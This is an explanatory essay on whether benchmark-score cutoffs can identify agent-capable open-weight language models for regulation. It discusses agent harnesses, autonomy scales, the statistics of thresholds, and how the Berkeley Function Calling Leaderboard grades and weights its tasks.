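# Benchmark-score cutoffs as a way to identify agent-capable open-weight models

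## Open models, agents and the proposal to sort by score

A benchmark-score cutoff sorts AI models into two classes by whether they reach a chosen score on a standard test. Some proposals for governing AI would let people build and use AI *tools* fairly freely but put much heavier duties on *agents*, systems that carry out tasks on their own. These proposals leave open how to tell which of the thousands of language models that anyone can already download are tools and which are agents. A cutoff might settle the question, though a regulator could instead decide by a model's features, such as how its developer trained it.

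An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour, and developers set them by training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further, whereas developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all published open-weight models. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks.

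### One run of an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model run in a loop where it chooses actions, sees their results and continues until a task is done. The software that supplies the tools and runs the loop is called the *scaffold*, or harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes one such run in Codex CLI, the company's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that describes the project. The scaffold builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the format for calling each, a note of the current folder, and the user's request. The model outputs a short piece of structured text that names the shell tool and a command, `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The file stays unopened until the scaffold recognises the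 call and runs the command. The scaffold then adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The next output may be another call, such as one that writes the diagram into the file, and the scaffold handles it in the same way. When an output contains an ordinary message and no call (here, a note that the diagram is in place), the scaffold shows the message to the user and stops.

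The prompt grows with every round, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it passes a set length. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists this context management as one of four things a harness must have. The others are the loop, the interface to tools, and controls that work even if the model doesn't follow instructions, such as limits and checks on the work. Macedo pointed out that without the loop, the system answers once and stops. He also noted that a harness doesn't require a particular model or any change to the model's weights. Codex can send its prompts to any server that implements the right interface.

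The same weights file can therefore serve as a chatbot in one program and an agent in another, and no one can tell which from the file alone. Testing has a related difficulty because the model and the harness jointly produce every agent score, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) stresses. Agency also comes in degrees. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade it along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

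### Why sort the models

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that the most acute risks come from AI that combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at them). He proposed preventing that combination and encouraging systems that lack at least one of the three properties, which he calls Tool AI. The makers and operators of an AI with all three would be strictly liable for the harm it does, whether or not anyone proves fault. Those who could show that their system is weak, narrow or "passive" would face ordinary liability.

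Aguirre also set out tiers of regulation, under which the finding on autonomy comes close to settling whether anyone may publish a strong open-weight model. If a general model matches human experts over a broad range of tasks but is weak in autonomy, its developer must register it before training and get a safety case approved, with independent audits, before release. If the model is also strong in autonomy, a national authority must approve the safety plan before training starts, and the safety case must cover, among other things, a killswitch that cannot be removed. It is hard to see how a developer could build one into weights that strangers will run and edit on their own machines. Aguirre allowed no exemption for open-weight models and wanted assessors to assume that people will strip out any guardrail that can be removed.

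Classifying a model as an agent after its weights are published comes too late to stop its spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no one can withdraw all the copies once people have downloaded the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists another risk of release, which is that the developer can no longer observe or trace what users do with the model. A classification could still bind parties whom a regulator can find, such as companies that host the model or sell products built on it. But if a regulator wrongly classifies an agent as a tool, copies will spread with official approval until someone notices, and correcting the mistake will not remove them.

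Aguirre's wording already suggests a test of performance. A system counts as strongly autonomous if it performs many-step tasks without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to perform" them. Similarly, he defines passive AI as very limited in its ability to act alone "even under modest modification". He gave OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy, but said elsewhere in the essay that wrappers can turn language models into agents. Since nearly any model can be given a wrapper, the two statements are consistent only if strong autonomy depends on how well the wrapped model performs. He left the definitions to standards that company consortia would write with NGOs and government agencies, and he did not quantify "easily". A score cutoff is one way to do so.

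### Agent-trained and agent-capable

Feature-based sorting classifies a model by properties that can be inspected without measuring how well it works. The sorter reads the documentation, usually a summary called a model card, checks whether the model has a set format for tool calls, and looks at which training stages the developer has disclosed. Google's *FunctionGemma model card* makes this easy by listing tool definitions and records of tool use among the training data for a small model that Google published for others to adapt. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) used a feature test to choose models for *AgentFloor*, a benchmark of tool use, keeping those that return tool calls in the dedicated field and excluding those that mix the calls into ordinary text. Feature-based sorting depends on what developers choose to disclose. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who studied Gemma, Ministral and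 Qwen models in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, noted that the exact training recipes are not fully public. Open-weight models also tend to be modified and redistributed many times, often across jurisdictions, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out. After a few rounds of this, the card may describe an earlier version of the model.

Even complete disclosure would reveal only how a model was trained. A model is *agent-trained* if its developer trained it on multi-step tool use. It is *agent-capable* if it can complete multi-step tasks when someone runs it as an agent, however its developer trained it. A model with one of these properties usually has the other, but it can have either one alone.

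Oh and colleagues found that models can complete some tool-use tasks before they are trained to follow instructions or use tools. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, which produces a *base model*, then train it further to follow instructions and, in many cases, to use tools. The researchers took 14 models with both versions public and tested both on benchmarks that require several rounds of tool calls. They gave the base versions a light scaffold, consisting of a simple system prompt and a lenient parser that accepts loosely formatted calls. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), eight base models solved an average of 5.6% of tasks per attempt (pass@1) without the scaffold and 15.6% with it. With the scaffold, they solved an average of 49.1% of tasks at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32).

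These base models are not polished agents. If all the tasks had been equally hard, 32 attempts at a 15.6% success rate would have solved nearly every one. The models solved only 49.1%, so many tasks stayed out of reach however often they tried. A user also needs a way to tell which of the 32 attempts worked. And because the training recipes are not public, outsiders cannot rule out that the base models saw some tool use in their first stage of training. Still, someone sorting models by agent training would probably class all eight as tools, even though a patient user could get them to solve about half of a multi-step benchmark. Karmakar and Chatterjee's protocol would have missed much of this ability, since they counted any call that had to be extracted from text as no call.

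FunctionGemma, by contrast, has only 270 million parameters, and Google trained it specifically for function calling, on data that included calls, the functions' responses and the model's closing summaries. This is a short form of multi-step use, but a feature test would very likely flag it. Google reports a score of 61.6% on BFCL's simplest category, where one call is enough, and 20.8% on the hardest of the categories it lists. If each of five calls succeeded independently 61.6% of the time, all five would succeed about 9% of the time. Google does not present the model as a finished agent and tells users to train it further for their own task. In AgentFloor, which has 30 tasks ranging from plain instructions to long plans, FunctionGemma came last of 16 open-weight models.

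All 16 models had passed the same feature test, which is weak evidence of what they could do. In the runs that Karmakar and Chatterjee matched against GPT-5, Gemma 4 26B, the best of the 16 overall, succeeded every time on tasks that need a single tool call and never on the planning tasks, which allow up to ten steps. GPT-5 scored only about 10% on those planning tasks, so Gemma 4 26B's failure reflects the difficulty of the tasks as well as its own limits. A list of models that support tool calls would not distinguish Gemma 4 26B from FunctionGemma.

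Feature tests are meant to identify agent training, while score cutoffs are meant to identify agent capability. Aguirre's definition depends on what a system can do or can easily be made to do, so the purpose of a cutoff fits it better. Whether a cutoff is also more accurate depends on the score used.

### Three scores, and two ways they mislead

Three measures are the likeliest candidates for a cutoff:

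- **Function-calling leaderboards.** BFCL, the best known, gives a model a request and descriptions of some functions, and checks whether the model produces the right calls. Much of it concerns single calls, though newer parts run over several turns.
- **Software-engineering agent benchmarks.** In SWE-bench an agent receives a real code repository and a report of a problem from the project's history, and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. The score is the share of problems it resolves, so it reflects long chains of action, but all of them in programming.
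- **Task horizons.** METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A 50% horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

*Elicitation* is the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's best performance, through better prompts, better tools, repeated attempts or further training. A scaffold raised the base models' score from 5.6% to 15.6%, and repeated attempts then raised it to 49.1%, with no change to the weights. Further training does change the weights, and it can also raise scores. Google measured FunctionGemma at 58% on a set of phone commands, such as creating a calendar event or turning on the flashlight, and at 85% after further training on that kind of task. The company that runs a closed model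 can refuse such training, but anyone with the hardware can do it to an open-weight model after the regulator has finished testing. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester did not try very hard, and a cutoff treats both cases the same.

*Contamination*, by contrast, raises scores. It occurs when a benchmark's tasks or answers are in a model's training data, or within the model's reach during the test, and it lets the model score well on problems it could not otherwise solve. Karmakar and Chatterjee designed AgentFloor to prevent this. Its tasks use a small invented database held in memory, with no file system or outside services, and they judged that the material had no plausible way to have entered a model's training data. They then released the benchmark with the full record of their runs, so developers can train later models on both.

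## Drawing a line on a graded ability

A cutoff sorts models into two groups, but agency comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each of their four properties on a scale from 0 to 5.

*Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction, and its scale follows the one used for self-driving cars. A level 1 system automates a single task, a level 3 system does most tasks alone but needs human input on critical decisions, and a level 5 system needs no oversight. *Efficacy* is the power to affect the surroundings. Its grade combines how much a system can change with where it acts: in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or directly in the physical world. Limited power in the physical world and moderate power exercised through people are both grade 3. *Goal complexity* runs from one simple goal to many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order. At the highest level,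 the system generates its own goals. *Generality* runs from a single speciality, such as one game, to the whole range of human cognitive work.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four real systems in this way:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
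| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo rates higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and lower on every other property. The Waymo car rates higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy, the same on goal complexity, and lower on generality. Which of the two is more of an agent depends on how much each property counts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add up the levels, but doing so gives Waymo 14 and Claude 13, while counting generality three times gives Waymo 18 and Claude 19.

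Researchers disagree about which properties make an AI system an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists five: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists four: interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists three: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal. Only independence from human direction appears on all three lists, though not always under the same name.

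A benchmark score is a better proxy for some of these properties than for others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggested gauging goal complexity by the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured in human effort, which is close to what a task horizon measures. Efficacy depends largely on the tools and the environment, so no test of the weights alone could grade it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel wrote that choosing and validating a metric for each property remained a large task.

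### Autonomy as a design choice

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. On their account, a developer can choose the level of autonomy without changing the agent's capability.

Their example is one agent, with the same model, tools and environment at every level, working on a report about the use of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or writes summaries on request. At level 2 the user and agent divide the steps between them. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user about direction. At level 4 it stops only for things like login details or approval of a consequential action. At level 5 it completes the report by itself, and the user can only read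 the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

All five versions contain the same model, so a test of the model gives them the same score. Feng and colleagues concluded that capability benchmarks alone cannot reveal an agent's autonomy, and proposed an "assisted evaluation." The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, T, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a person gives it level 4 help, such as approvals, then level 3 help, and so on until it reaches T. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach T. Someone still has to choose T, so this method also needs a cutoff.

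The argument is persuasive for finished products, whose developers choose how often the agent checks with its user. It is weaker for open-weight models, because whoever downloads the weights makes that choice. Even if a developer trains a model to ask permission before each step, a user can write a scaffold that automatically approves every request. The useful question for a regulator is how high a level of autonomy the model would support, which is close to Aguirre's test of what a system "can easily be made to perform". An unaided benchmark run gives evidence of that level.

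A benchmark score is incomplete evidence of agent capability. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that earns money entirely by itself and another that can do so only after a user clicks to approve. The second would fail a test that allowed no human help, yet they judge the risks of the two to be similar. A high score is also ambiguous. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* treats agency as independent of intelligence, but success on an agent benchmark requires both, and the score does not show how much each contributed.

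### Natural gaps and conventional lines

Even if agency comes in degrees, a cutoff can separate models that really differ. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line*, a textbook passage on vague words, calls it the line-drawing fallacy to argue that a line through a graded property is arbitrary and the two classes are therefore not really different. No one can point to the exact shade at which red becomes orange, but some things are clearly red and others clearly are not. Similarly, FunctionGemma and the strongest open-weight coding models differ greatly in what they can do as agents, wherever the line falls.

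The objection does force a choice between two kinds of line. One falls in a *natural gap*, a stretch of the scale with few or no cases between two clusters, so moving it slightly reclassifies few cases. The other is a *conventional line*, which cuts through a continuous spread at an agreed point. A speed limit is an example, since a car does not become dangerous the moment it passes 50 kilometres an hour.

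High blood pressure, or hypertension, is a well-studied example of a conventional cutoff. According to *The Blood Pressure "Uncertainty Range"*, blood pressure in the general population follows a smooth bell-shaped curve with no natural gap. Doctors diagnose hypertension from 140/90, where the first number is the pressure during a heartbeat and the second is the pressure between beats. *Do we really need a new definition of dyslexia?*, which compares dyslexia with hypertension, points out that a patient at 139 is not qualitatively different from one at 141. The cutoff is where many in the medical profession agree that the benefits of medication outweigh its side effects.

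Because the line depends on agreement, it can differ between guidelines and change over time. *Variation in hypertension clinical practice guidelines* found that 44 of the 46 guidelines that gave a number used 140/90, while a 2017 American guideline used 130/80 and an Egyptian one used 150/95. The American change was partly due to a clinical trial, SPRINT. Doctors have also changed which number they rely on. According to *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time*, early twentieth-century doctors looked for a first number above 150, while from the 1940s doctors relied mainly on a second number of at least 100.

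A small change in a cutoff can greatly change how many cases it flags. *Older age and sex differences in the proportion of vital signs* compared the two current thresholds for the first number in a blood pressure reading. It reported that lowering the threshold from 140 to 130 raised the share of readings flagged as abnormal from 13.3% to 27.0% among women aged 45 to 54. The share would have changed little if there had been a natural gap in the readings between the two thresholds.

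The legal scholar Adam Kolber argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that lawmakers cannot draw a meaningful line on a spectrum without a shared way of representing amounts, or at least knowledge of what follows from drawing it in a particular place. Benchmark scores partly meet the first condition, since everyone can read "50% of tasks solved" in the same way, but they measure task success and only indirectly agency. Meeting the second would take evidence of what people do with models just above and just below the line, and of what the extra duties cost. Trials like SPRINT provide this kind of evidence for blood-pressure guidelines.

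It is harder to draw a line when several properties matter, but still possible. *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021) explains why courts usually treat something as either an X or a non-X instead of giving a 60% X 60% of the treatment. Graduated treatment would require judges to rank the in-between cases, which they generally cannot do when several criteria matter. Blood pressure has two numbers, and a patient meets the definition of hypertension if either is too high on two different days. A rule for agents could likewise combine several properties by setting a minimum for each. A single benchmark score is not enough to apply such a rule, because a model that scores high on one kind of task may still have low generality.

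### Checking for a gap

To look for a natural gap, a tester would run many models on the same tasks, with the same scaffold and effort, and plot how many models land at each score. A gap would appear as two peaks with few models between them. The tester would then check whether two overlapping bell curves fit the scores better than one, by more than chance would explain. Finally, the tester would repeat the process with fresh tasks, other scaffolds and newer models, since a gap that newer models fill in only reflected which models were available at the time.

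Some gaps in scores come from which models are included. Leaderboards often depend on submissions, and developers have little reason to submit weak models. Many open-weight models are also modified copies of a few originals. Fifty variants of one model will tend to score close to it, and a gap next to them may only mean that nobody has published a model of intermediate strength.

A test can also produce a gap by itself. Suppose that every task on a benchmark requires ten correct steps, and that each step succeeds independently. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 11% of the tasks. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 97% it completes 74%. Steady gains in per-step accuracy would therefore look like a jump across the middle of the scale. The jump may still matter in practice, since users care whether the whole task gets done, but its position depends on the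 number of steps per task. With three steps, the same models would score 51%, 73% and 91%.

Without evidence beyond the scores, a gap would also not establish that the models above it are agent-capable. It could instead separate models that write good code from those that don't, or models trained on the benchmark from those that weren't.

### What a cutoff has to match

Both kinds of line need a *reference list*, a set of models that someone has already classed as agent-capable or not by a better method than the score. Two figures then describe the cutoff's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of agent-capable models that the cutoff flags, and *specificity* is the share of other models that it does not flag.

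Suppose 40 of 200 open-weight models are agent-capable, and a benchmark cutoff has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The cutoff flags 36 of the 40 agent-capable models and misses 4. It also wrongly flags 15% of the other 160, or 24 models. Only 36 of the 60 flagged models, or 60%, are agent-capable, so 90% sensitivity does not mean that 90% of the flags are correct.

The difference comes from the *base rate*, the share of agent-capable models in the group being sorted. If only 10 of the 200 were agent-capable, the same cutoff would flag 9 of them and about 28 others, so only about 24% of its flags would be right. If 100 were agent-capable, it would flag 90 correctly and 15 wrongly, so 86% would be right. A cutoff that looks accurate on a list of prominent recent models could therefore produce mostly false alarms when a regulator applies it to every model on a download site, where many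 are small or old.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences. The 24 false positives would impose agent duties, with their delay and expense, on people who publish or host ordinary tools. The 4 false negatives would circulate as approved tools and could not be recalled. A regulator more worried about false negatives could lower the cutoff and accept more false positives, but would need the reference list to know how many.

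There is no agreed list of agent-capable models, partly because there is no agreed definition of an agent. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, quote the Singapore government's January 2026 framework for agentic AI: "There is no consensus on what defines an agent". Lassiter and Bent note that OpenAI defines agents by whether they independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic defines them by whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that uses a model to fill in steps of a fixed workflow could meet the first definition but not the second.

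Existing catalogues of agents list systems. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), the first of them, proposed no definition and left out systems that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, a line set by convention through comparison with one product. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used more explicit criteria in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. A system had to be publicly available and prominent enough, reach at least intermediate autonomy, make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer, and adapt to new tasks. The index included 30 of 95 candidates.

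Three tool calls is a sensible convention for choosing which products to study, but the resulting list could not be used to check a cutoff for open-weight models. Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and correspondence with developers and did not run the agents on benchmarks. Nearly all the products on the list depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose leading models are closed. A single product can also offer both ordinary chat, at level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and a research mode at levels 3 to 5.

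Using a second benchmark as the reference would be easier, but two benchmarks can agree because they share a fault, such as tasks that leaked into the same training data. A better reference list would start from a sample of models across the whole range of scores, including some that look like plain chatbots. Several teams would first agree on a fixed budget and on what counts as success, and then each team would use that budget to try to make every model work as an agent on new tasks. The list would also have to be long. If it contained 40 agent-capable models and the cutoff caught 36, the observed sensitivity would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 77% to 96%.

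### Models near the line

A score is also an estimate, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks. If a model's true success rate is *p* and the benchmark has *n* independent tasks, the standard deviation of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*. For a true rate of 50%, that range is about 46% to 54% on 500 tasks and 36% to 64% on 50 tasks.

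If a regulator sets the cutoff at 50%, a model with a true success rate of 52% belongs above it, but would score below it about one time in six on 500 tasks and about one time in three on 50. A model with a true rate of 60% would almost never score below 50% on 500 tasks, but would do so about 6% of the time on 50. Random error therefore mostly misclassifies models close to the cutoff, and there will be many of these if a conventional cutoff falls where scores are concentrated.

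The same noise can hide a natural gap. Two equally large groups of scores, each following a bell curve, form two visible humps only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. On a 50-task benchmark, that means more than 14 percentage points, even if every model within a group has the same ability.

A model's score also varies when the same test is repeated. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of SWE-bench. They tried each model with two scaffolds and two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, which in theory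 removes the randomness, because the software and hardware that run the models introduce small differences. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

This variation is smaller than the formula suggests. Qwen3-32B, for example, averaged 23.9% with one scaffold, and its runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, while the formula gives 1.9. This is probably because a model solves some tasks every time and others never, so only the remaining tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, shows this pattern. In five runs of the same set-up with the model GLM-5.1, 15 of 32 test cases passed every time, one failed every time and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. The researchers chose a mid-range model to expose such variation, so a very weak or very strong one would probably have varied less.

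Averaging several runs reduces the error from run-to-run variation, but not the error from the choice of tasks. Repeated runs would be enough for a rule that concerned only performance on those 500 tasks, but a rule that takes the score as a sign of general ability needs more tasks, and more varied ones.

A regulator would also have to specify which run counts. DeepSWE-preview, another of the models, averaged 31.4% with one scaffold, and its ten runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Its average is above a 30% cutoff, but a developer who wanted to avoid agent duties could truthfully report a run below the cutoff. Requiring developers to report the average of a number of runs fixed in advance would prevent that.

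Regulators could also borrow the medical idea of an uncertainty range around a threshold. With a 50% cutoff on a 500-task benchmark, they might flag models that score above 54.4%, clear those below 45.6%, and test the rest further. On a 50-task benchmark, every model scoring between 36% and 64% would need further testing.

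## Function-calling leaderboards

Agents act through function calls, so a test of function calling is a natural place to look for a cutoff. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe their leaderboard as the de facto standard for such tests.

### How BFCL grades a call

Most BFCL tasks consist of a single request, which the model has to turn into the right call. G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's introductory notes, describes a function named `get_current_weather`. It takes a location, which is required, and a unit, either celsius or fahrenheit. If a user asks for the weather in San Francisco, a correct call in BFCL's standard notation is:

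`[get_current_weather(location="San Francisco")]`

The grader can check this call without running it. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), it parses the text into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares the tree with a reference. The name must match, the required arguments must be present, and each value must be one the answer key permits. A key for this question might permit both "San Francisco" and "San Francisco, CA" and let the model omit the unit.

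For some tasks, the right answer is to make no call. The *BFCL-v4* documentation for EvalScope, a testing tool that includes the benchmark, gives an example in which the user asks for the area of a triangle and the only available function computes body mass index. A model that can never produce a valid call would pass every task of this kind. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores in this category for Minerva-7B and Moonlight-16B, two models that struggle even with simple calls.

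The multi-turn tasks have a different grader, whose source code *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examines. Each of the 200 conversations has four variants. The base variant contains everything the model needs, the second contains the same information in a longer context, the third withholds a function at one point, and the fourth withholds a detail of the user's request. The user's messages come from a fixed script. The model's calls run on simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account and a car, while the reference calls run on a second copy of those services. After each of the user's turns, the grader checks that the two copies are in the same visible state and that the model's results include every result the reference calls returned. One failed turn fails the whole conversation. The grader allows extra calls if the final state is still right, but it fails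 a turn without any call whenever the reference has one.

### Four versions and their weights

The Berkeley team published the first version in February 2024, with single calls written by experts. Version 2, in August 2024, added "live" requests contributed by companies and users, and version 3 added the multi-turn conversations a month later. Version 4, in July 2025, added what the team calls agentic tasks, in which the model searches the web or manages a memory. EvalScope gives V4's weights, and the number of tasks in each group follows from its list of subsets:

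| Group | Share of V4 score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic (web search and memory) | 40% | 665 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 800 |
| Live single requests | 10% | 1,351 |
| Non-live single requests | 10% | 1,150 |
| Hallucination (no call is right) | 10% | 1,124 |

Single requests make up about 71% of V4's tasks and 30% of its score. A model that handled all of them perfectly and failed everything else would score 30% on V4, but 100% on a test made only of single requests. A 70% cutoff written into law in mid-2024 would therefore have meant something quite different a year later. There is no simple way to convert the old scores to new ones, because two models with the same single-request score can differ widely on the newer parts.

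Even within one version, the overall score depends on which categories the tester runs. According to the project's package page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the summary scores count skipped categories as zero. Web search is easy to skip because it needs an account with an outside search service. In a small sample run shown by EvalScope, qwen-plus scores 52.1% overall. If the tester had skipped the agentic tasks, the same answers would have scored about 38%.

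The grading rules also change between releases. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that for a short time in 2024 the multi-turn grader checked what a model did on the turn where something was missing, until the leaderboard's team dropped the check that November. A legal cutoff would have to name an exact release of the software and be reset whenever the regulator moved to a newer one.

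### A cutoff applied to eleven models

In *Reasoning through Exploration*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2025) report V3 scores for ten open models and for EGPO-4B, which they trained from one of the ten, Qwen3-4B. Their single-turn score is the average of the live and non-live group scores.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO-4B | 4 | 84.92% | 56.25% |
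| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 84.21% | 47.50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 671 | 78.22% | 44.50% |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 80.80% | 41.25% |
| ToolACE-MT | 8 | 78.23% | 40.25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 83.37% | 39.62% |
| watt-tool-8B | 8 | 81.71% | 37.88% |
| BitAgent-8B | 8 | 81.71% | 37.75% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 8 | 82.54% | 37.00% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 80.90% | 17.88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 78.19% | 15.75% |

If a regulator sets a cutoff at 80% on the single-turn tasks, eight of the eleven models are above it, and DeepSeek-R1, ToolACE-MT and Qwen3-4B are below. If the cutoff is instead 40% on the multi-turn tasks, which is close to the middle of that column, only five models are above it. Seven models change class between the two tests. Five of them, including Llama 4 Maverick, drop below the cutoff, while DeepSeek-R1 and ToolACE-MT move above it.

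Single-turn scores are hardly usable for sorting models, because fewer than seven points separate the best from the worst. Llama 4 Maverick gets 88% on the non-live calls but fails more than four in five of the multi-turn conversations. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) also reports models that score near the ceiling on non-live calls but fail the multi-turn categories. EngGPT2-16B, an open Italian model, scored 1.00% on multi-turn conversations.

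Multi-turn scores vary much more between models, but a 40% cutoff falls where scores are close together. ToolACE-MT is just above it and Qwen3-235B just below, a difference of five conversations out of 800. The test set-up can change a score by more than that. Hao and colleagues got 15.75% for Qwen3-4B, while Kovalenko and Redchych got 21.9% for what appears to be the same model on the same four categories, using a later release of the software.

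### Small models trained for function calling

EGPO-4B has the highest multi-turn score in the table and also beats the closed models Hao and colleagues included, such as GPT-4o (42.50%) and GPT-5 (28.50%). They trained it by reinforcement learning on 88,759 examples from two other public datasets. An output earned the reward only if its reasoning had the required format and its call matched the reference in a syntax-tree comparison, similar to the one BFCL uses for single calls. The training raised Qwen3-4B's multi-turn score by 40.5 points.

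EGPO-4B shows a real gain in the skill that BFCL tests, and a 4-billion-parameter model with that skill may be a useful component. Few people would expect it to be a better agent than DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2, yet a cutoff between 48% and 56% would flag only EGPO-4B. Whether this counts as a false positive depends on how it performs on long, varied tasks. Hao and colleagues tested it on two other benchmarks, ACEBench and API-Bank, but both are also about function calling.

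Salesforce trained the xLAM models for function calling. In Kovalenko and Redchych's runs, Llama-xLAM-2-8B averaged 70.1% over the four multi-turn categories and the smaller xLAM-2-3B averaged 58.1%, while the general-purpose Qwen3-8B reached 41.4%. Two recent closed models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 64.9% and 49.1% respectively. A 50% cutoff would therefore class the 3-billion-parameter xLAM model as agent-capable but not Haiku 5.5.

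V4's agentic part comes closer to a long task, because the model has to find information over several searches. Wizwand's *Tool Use on BFCL Agentic v4 (out-of-distribution)*, which collects results from published papers, lists the 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2 at 8% on web search and 15.7% on memory, and Qwen3-8B at 16% and 18.9%. xLAM-2 led by 29 points on multi-turn conversations, but it has no lead here and may even be behind. The web-search difference is only eight questions out of 100, so chance could account for some of it, but these scores are no evidence that the specialist is the better agent. At 32 billion parameters, xLAM-2 and Qwen3 are about equal on web search (31% and 32%), and xLAM-2 is well behind on memory (16.8% and 25%).

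One possible reason is that the scripted users in BFCL's conversations state every value a call needs, except details withheld on purpose. A model can do well by turning explicit instructions into correct calls, which the specialists were trained to do. In a web search, however, it has to work out what to look for next.

Using V4's overall score would reduce this problem but not remove it. If the two 8-billion-parameter models did equally well on single requests, V4's weights would still put the xLAM model about six points ahead, because its strength in conversations outweighs its weakness in search. A regulator could instead set a minimum for the agentic group alone. All eight models on Wizwand's list (xLAM models, Qwen3 models and two others) score below 40% on that group, so the minimum would have to be much lower than anyone would choose for the older parts.

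### Capable models with low scores

BFCL can only grade a call that its software recognises. Each model needs a *handler*, code that builds the prompt and decodes the reply, and Gorilla asks anyone who adds a model to write one. Models write calls in quite different formats. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) needed a parser that tries Python-style calls, several kinds of tags, JSON objects and a format like a web query string. If none fits, that benchmark records that the model made no call.

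Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured how much the prompt template and reply parser can affect a function-calling score. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open-weight coding model, with the settings documented for the wider Qwen2.5 family. The model wrote calls without the wrapper that the parser looks for, so the server reported no calls and no error, and the model scored 0% on simple Python calls. The score rose to 96% with the same weights when they switched to an adapter made for this model, which changes both the template that formats the prompt and the parser that reads the reply. When they changed only the template or only the parser, the software recognised calls in none of the 200 first replies, compared with 196 when they changed both.

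A separate test used 100 coding problems and five sizes of the same model, under the mismatched settings. The server reported zero calls for every size, but the number of replies containing text that looked like a call rose from 0 for the smallest model to 80 for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. This kind of mismatch therefore hides the most calls for the models that attempt them most often.

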